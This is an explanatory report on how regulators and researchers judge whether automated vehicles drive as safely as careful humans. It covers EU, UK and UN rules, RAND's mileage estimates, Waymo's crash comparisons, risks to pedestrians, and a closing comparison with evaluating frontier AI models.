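Both versions require a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft template sets no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes the drafters as saying they rely more on safety cases, safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Proposed guidance would let each manufacturer explain how it compares its system with a careful driver,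 and would not favor any one method.

| Rules | Required safety | Number for deaths | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2022/1426 | no more risk than comparable manual driving | 10⁻⁷ per hour, optional | in force |
| UK, 2024 Act | at least that of careful and competent drivers | none in the Act | principles in draft |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | at least that of a competent and careful driver | none | open to objections until January 2027 |
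| UN template (GTR No. 26) | the same | none | countries decide whether to adopt it |

The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems. Its road safety agency is updating voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027.

A careful driver is a stricter comparison than an average one, but how much stricter is unclear. About 30% of American road deaths involve a drunk driver. Excluding those deaths lowers the US rate from about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles to 0.84, and excluding deaths that involve speeding or tired drivers would lower it further. Two manufacturers could therefore both claim to match a careful driver while meeting quite different limits.

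### How many miles would prove it

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

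Real fleets will have some deaths, so demonstrating their safety takes many more miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent of the 275 million death-free miles is about 4 million injury-free miles.

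RAND's arithmetic still holds, although its estimate is now mainly of historical interest as a forecast of what testing could achieve, because companies have since collected their miles by carrying passengers. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025. Human drivers at the US average would cause about 1.5 deaths over that distance, and would cause none about 22% of the time. Even a record of no deaths would therefore support only an upper limit of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the national average.

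### What the crash data show

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers in the same cities. They counted crashes regardless of fault and adjusted the human rate to account for minor crashes that people never report.

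| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 85% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% fewer |
| Injury at an intersection between vehicles | 96% fewer |

Waymo's own later figures, covering 127 million miles, show about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80% fewer with any injury than the human baseline. Neither chance nor modest errors in that baseline could explain differences this large.

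Waymo employees chose the comparison, but outsiders can check part of it because operators must report crashes to the federal government. Insurance claims provide another check. In a 2024 joint study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re estimated that human drivers would have caused about 26 injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. Liability claims depend on who was at fault, so they are counted differently from the crashes in the first comparison.

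The results apply to one company's cars on the roads and in the weather where it chose to operate. Most of the miles were on city streets, with little snow and few motorways. The results also span several software versions, so they describe the service's record better than they predict how the next version will drive.

We can't yet tell from Waymo's injury data how many deaths its cars prevent. Suppose a fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but each crash is five times as likely to kill someone. Its death rate is then the same as theirs (0.2 × 5 = 1). Waymo's reduction in serious injuries makes this unlikely, since most fatal crashes are of the same kinds as serious-injury crashes. But a rare fault at high speed could still cause deaths while barely changing the injury data.

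A regulator also has to count deaths the same way for an automated fleet as for human drivers, or the fleet will look more dangerous than it is. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. If every fatal crash involved two cars and killed one person, a fleet exactly as safe as everyone else would be involved in twice as many deaths per mile as the national rate, because the national rate counts each death once rather than once for each car involved.

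Near misses could provide evidence sooner. GlobalAutoRegs summarises European Commission research from October 2026 that used recordings of American drivers, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, a researcher using only the distance to the vehicle ahead would pick out the crash about 88% of the time. An operator could use this measure to detect early that a new software version follows too closely. To estimate deaths from it, researchers would also need to know how often a near miss becomes a fatal crash, which may differ between human drivers and software.

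### Is safer than average safe enough?

A lower average risk can hide a higher risk to one group. Suppose 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians die each year in a city. If automated cars cut occupant deaths to 20 but raised pedestrian deaths to 60, total deaths would fall by 20%, but pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars, would face 50% more risk.

The EU defines unreasonable risk in terms of the overall level of risk, which on its face would permit this trade. A separate clause limits the trade by forbidding a system to prioritise the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside it. In Britain, PACTS (2024), a road safety group that advises Parliament, reports that the government planned a fairness principle to keep automated vehicles from making vulnerable road users less safe.

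Waymo's record doesn't show such a trade, since injuries to pedestrians fell by more than injuries overall. But testing each group separately takes longer. Pedestrians make up about 18% of American road deaths, so a fleet would have to drive about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that it kills no more of them than human drivers do.

A danger may also not show up in injury rates until it hurts someone. Waymo's overall injury figures remained excellent even though its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, when children might have been crossing. The cars ran the same software, so this was a common-cause failure, and Waymo recalled the software in late 2025.

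Comparisons with the average driver can also mislead passengers about their own risk. A careful driver might have half the average risk of a fatal crash, so switching to a taxi that is 20% safer than average would raise that person's risk by 60%. A drunk driver who takes the same taxi becomes much safer. The effect on total deaths therefore depends on whose driving the taxi replaces, and a vehicle that only matches the average could still save many lives if people mostly used it instead of driving drunk.

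The main argument against a stricter standard is that delaying deployment also causes deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND simulated the effect of allowing automated cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

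Whether releasing automated cars early saves lives overall can depend on how regulators respond to a disaster. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If automated cars did a tenth of the driving and were 20% safer than human drivers, they would save about 780 lives a year. Cars that were 80% safer would save about 3,100 a year. If the better cars arrive after five years either way, releasing the first ones early saves about 3,900 lives. But if an early disaster leads regulators to ban automated cars for two years just when the better ones are ready, about 6,200 more people would die during the ban, which is more than early release would have saved.

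Such a reaction is plausible. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because it said the company had withheld information, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a year later. Regulators could learn little about Cruise's average safety from one crash, but they did learn of a failure that a human driver would have been unlikely to repeat.

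When a fleet already has a large, well-measured reduction in serious injuries, waiting for proof that it also reduces deaths would be a mistake, because that proof may take billions of miles and people die in the meantime. The argument for early release is much weaker for a fleet that is only slightly better than average, since small errors in the comparison could hide that it is worse. A regulator could require a clear reduction in injuries overall and no sign of an increase for any major group, then allow the fleet to grow in steps as it drives more miles. Growing in steps would also limit the harm from a fault that the early data had missed.

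### What driving provides that frontier models lack

Structural engineers start with a definition of failure, a reference period and statistics on loads and strengths. Automated driving also has a definition of failure and a reference period, but the record of human drivers takes the place of much of the data on loads and strengths. The table compares automated driving with two of the AI uses discussed earlier.

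| Input | Automated driving | Hospital triage assistant | Frontier model misused for a major attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | a crash that injures or kills someone | a patient waits too long, which doctors may learn only later | an attack, whose link to the model may stay hidden |
| Exposure | hours or miles | patients ranked | serious attempts, most of which nobody sees |
| Baseline | human drivers on the same roads | nurses, if the hospital measures their errors | attacks without AI, too rare to give a reliable rate |

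The triage assistant could follow the driving example fairly closely. For the frontier model, all three inputs are weak, and collecting more records of use would not fix this. Waymo learns something from each uneventful mile because ordinary driving contains the same hazards that cause crashes. A chatbot's developer learns almost nothing from a million harmless requests about what would happen if a skilled attacker tried to build a weapon with it. The developer also has no equivalent of minor injuries, which are common enough to count and related closely enough to deaths to be informative. The closest equivalent is blocked requests for help with weapons, but nobody knows how many would have led to an attack.

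Driving may lose one of its advantages as the technology changes. GlobalAutoRegs also describes a Japanese proposal from October 2026 about vehicles in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's mistake or find its cause. The operator can still count crashes per mile, but each retraining would make the earlier miles weaker evidence, just as retraining a chatbot weakens the evidence from its earlier use.
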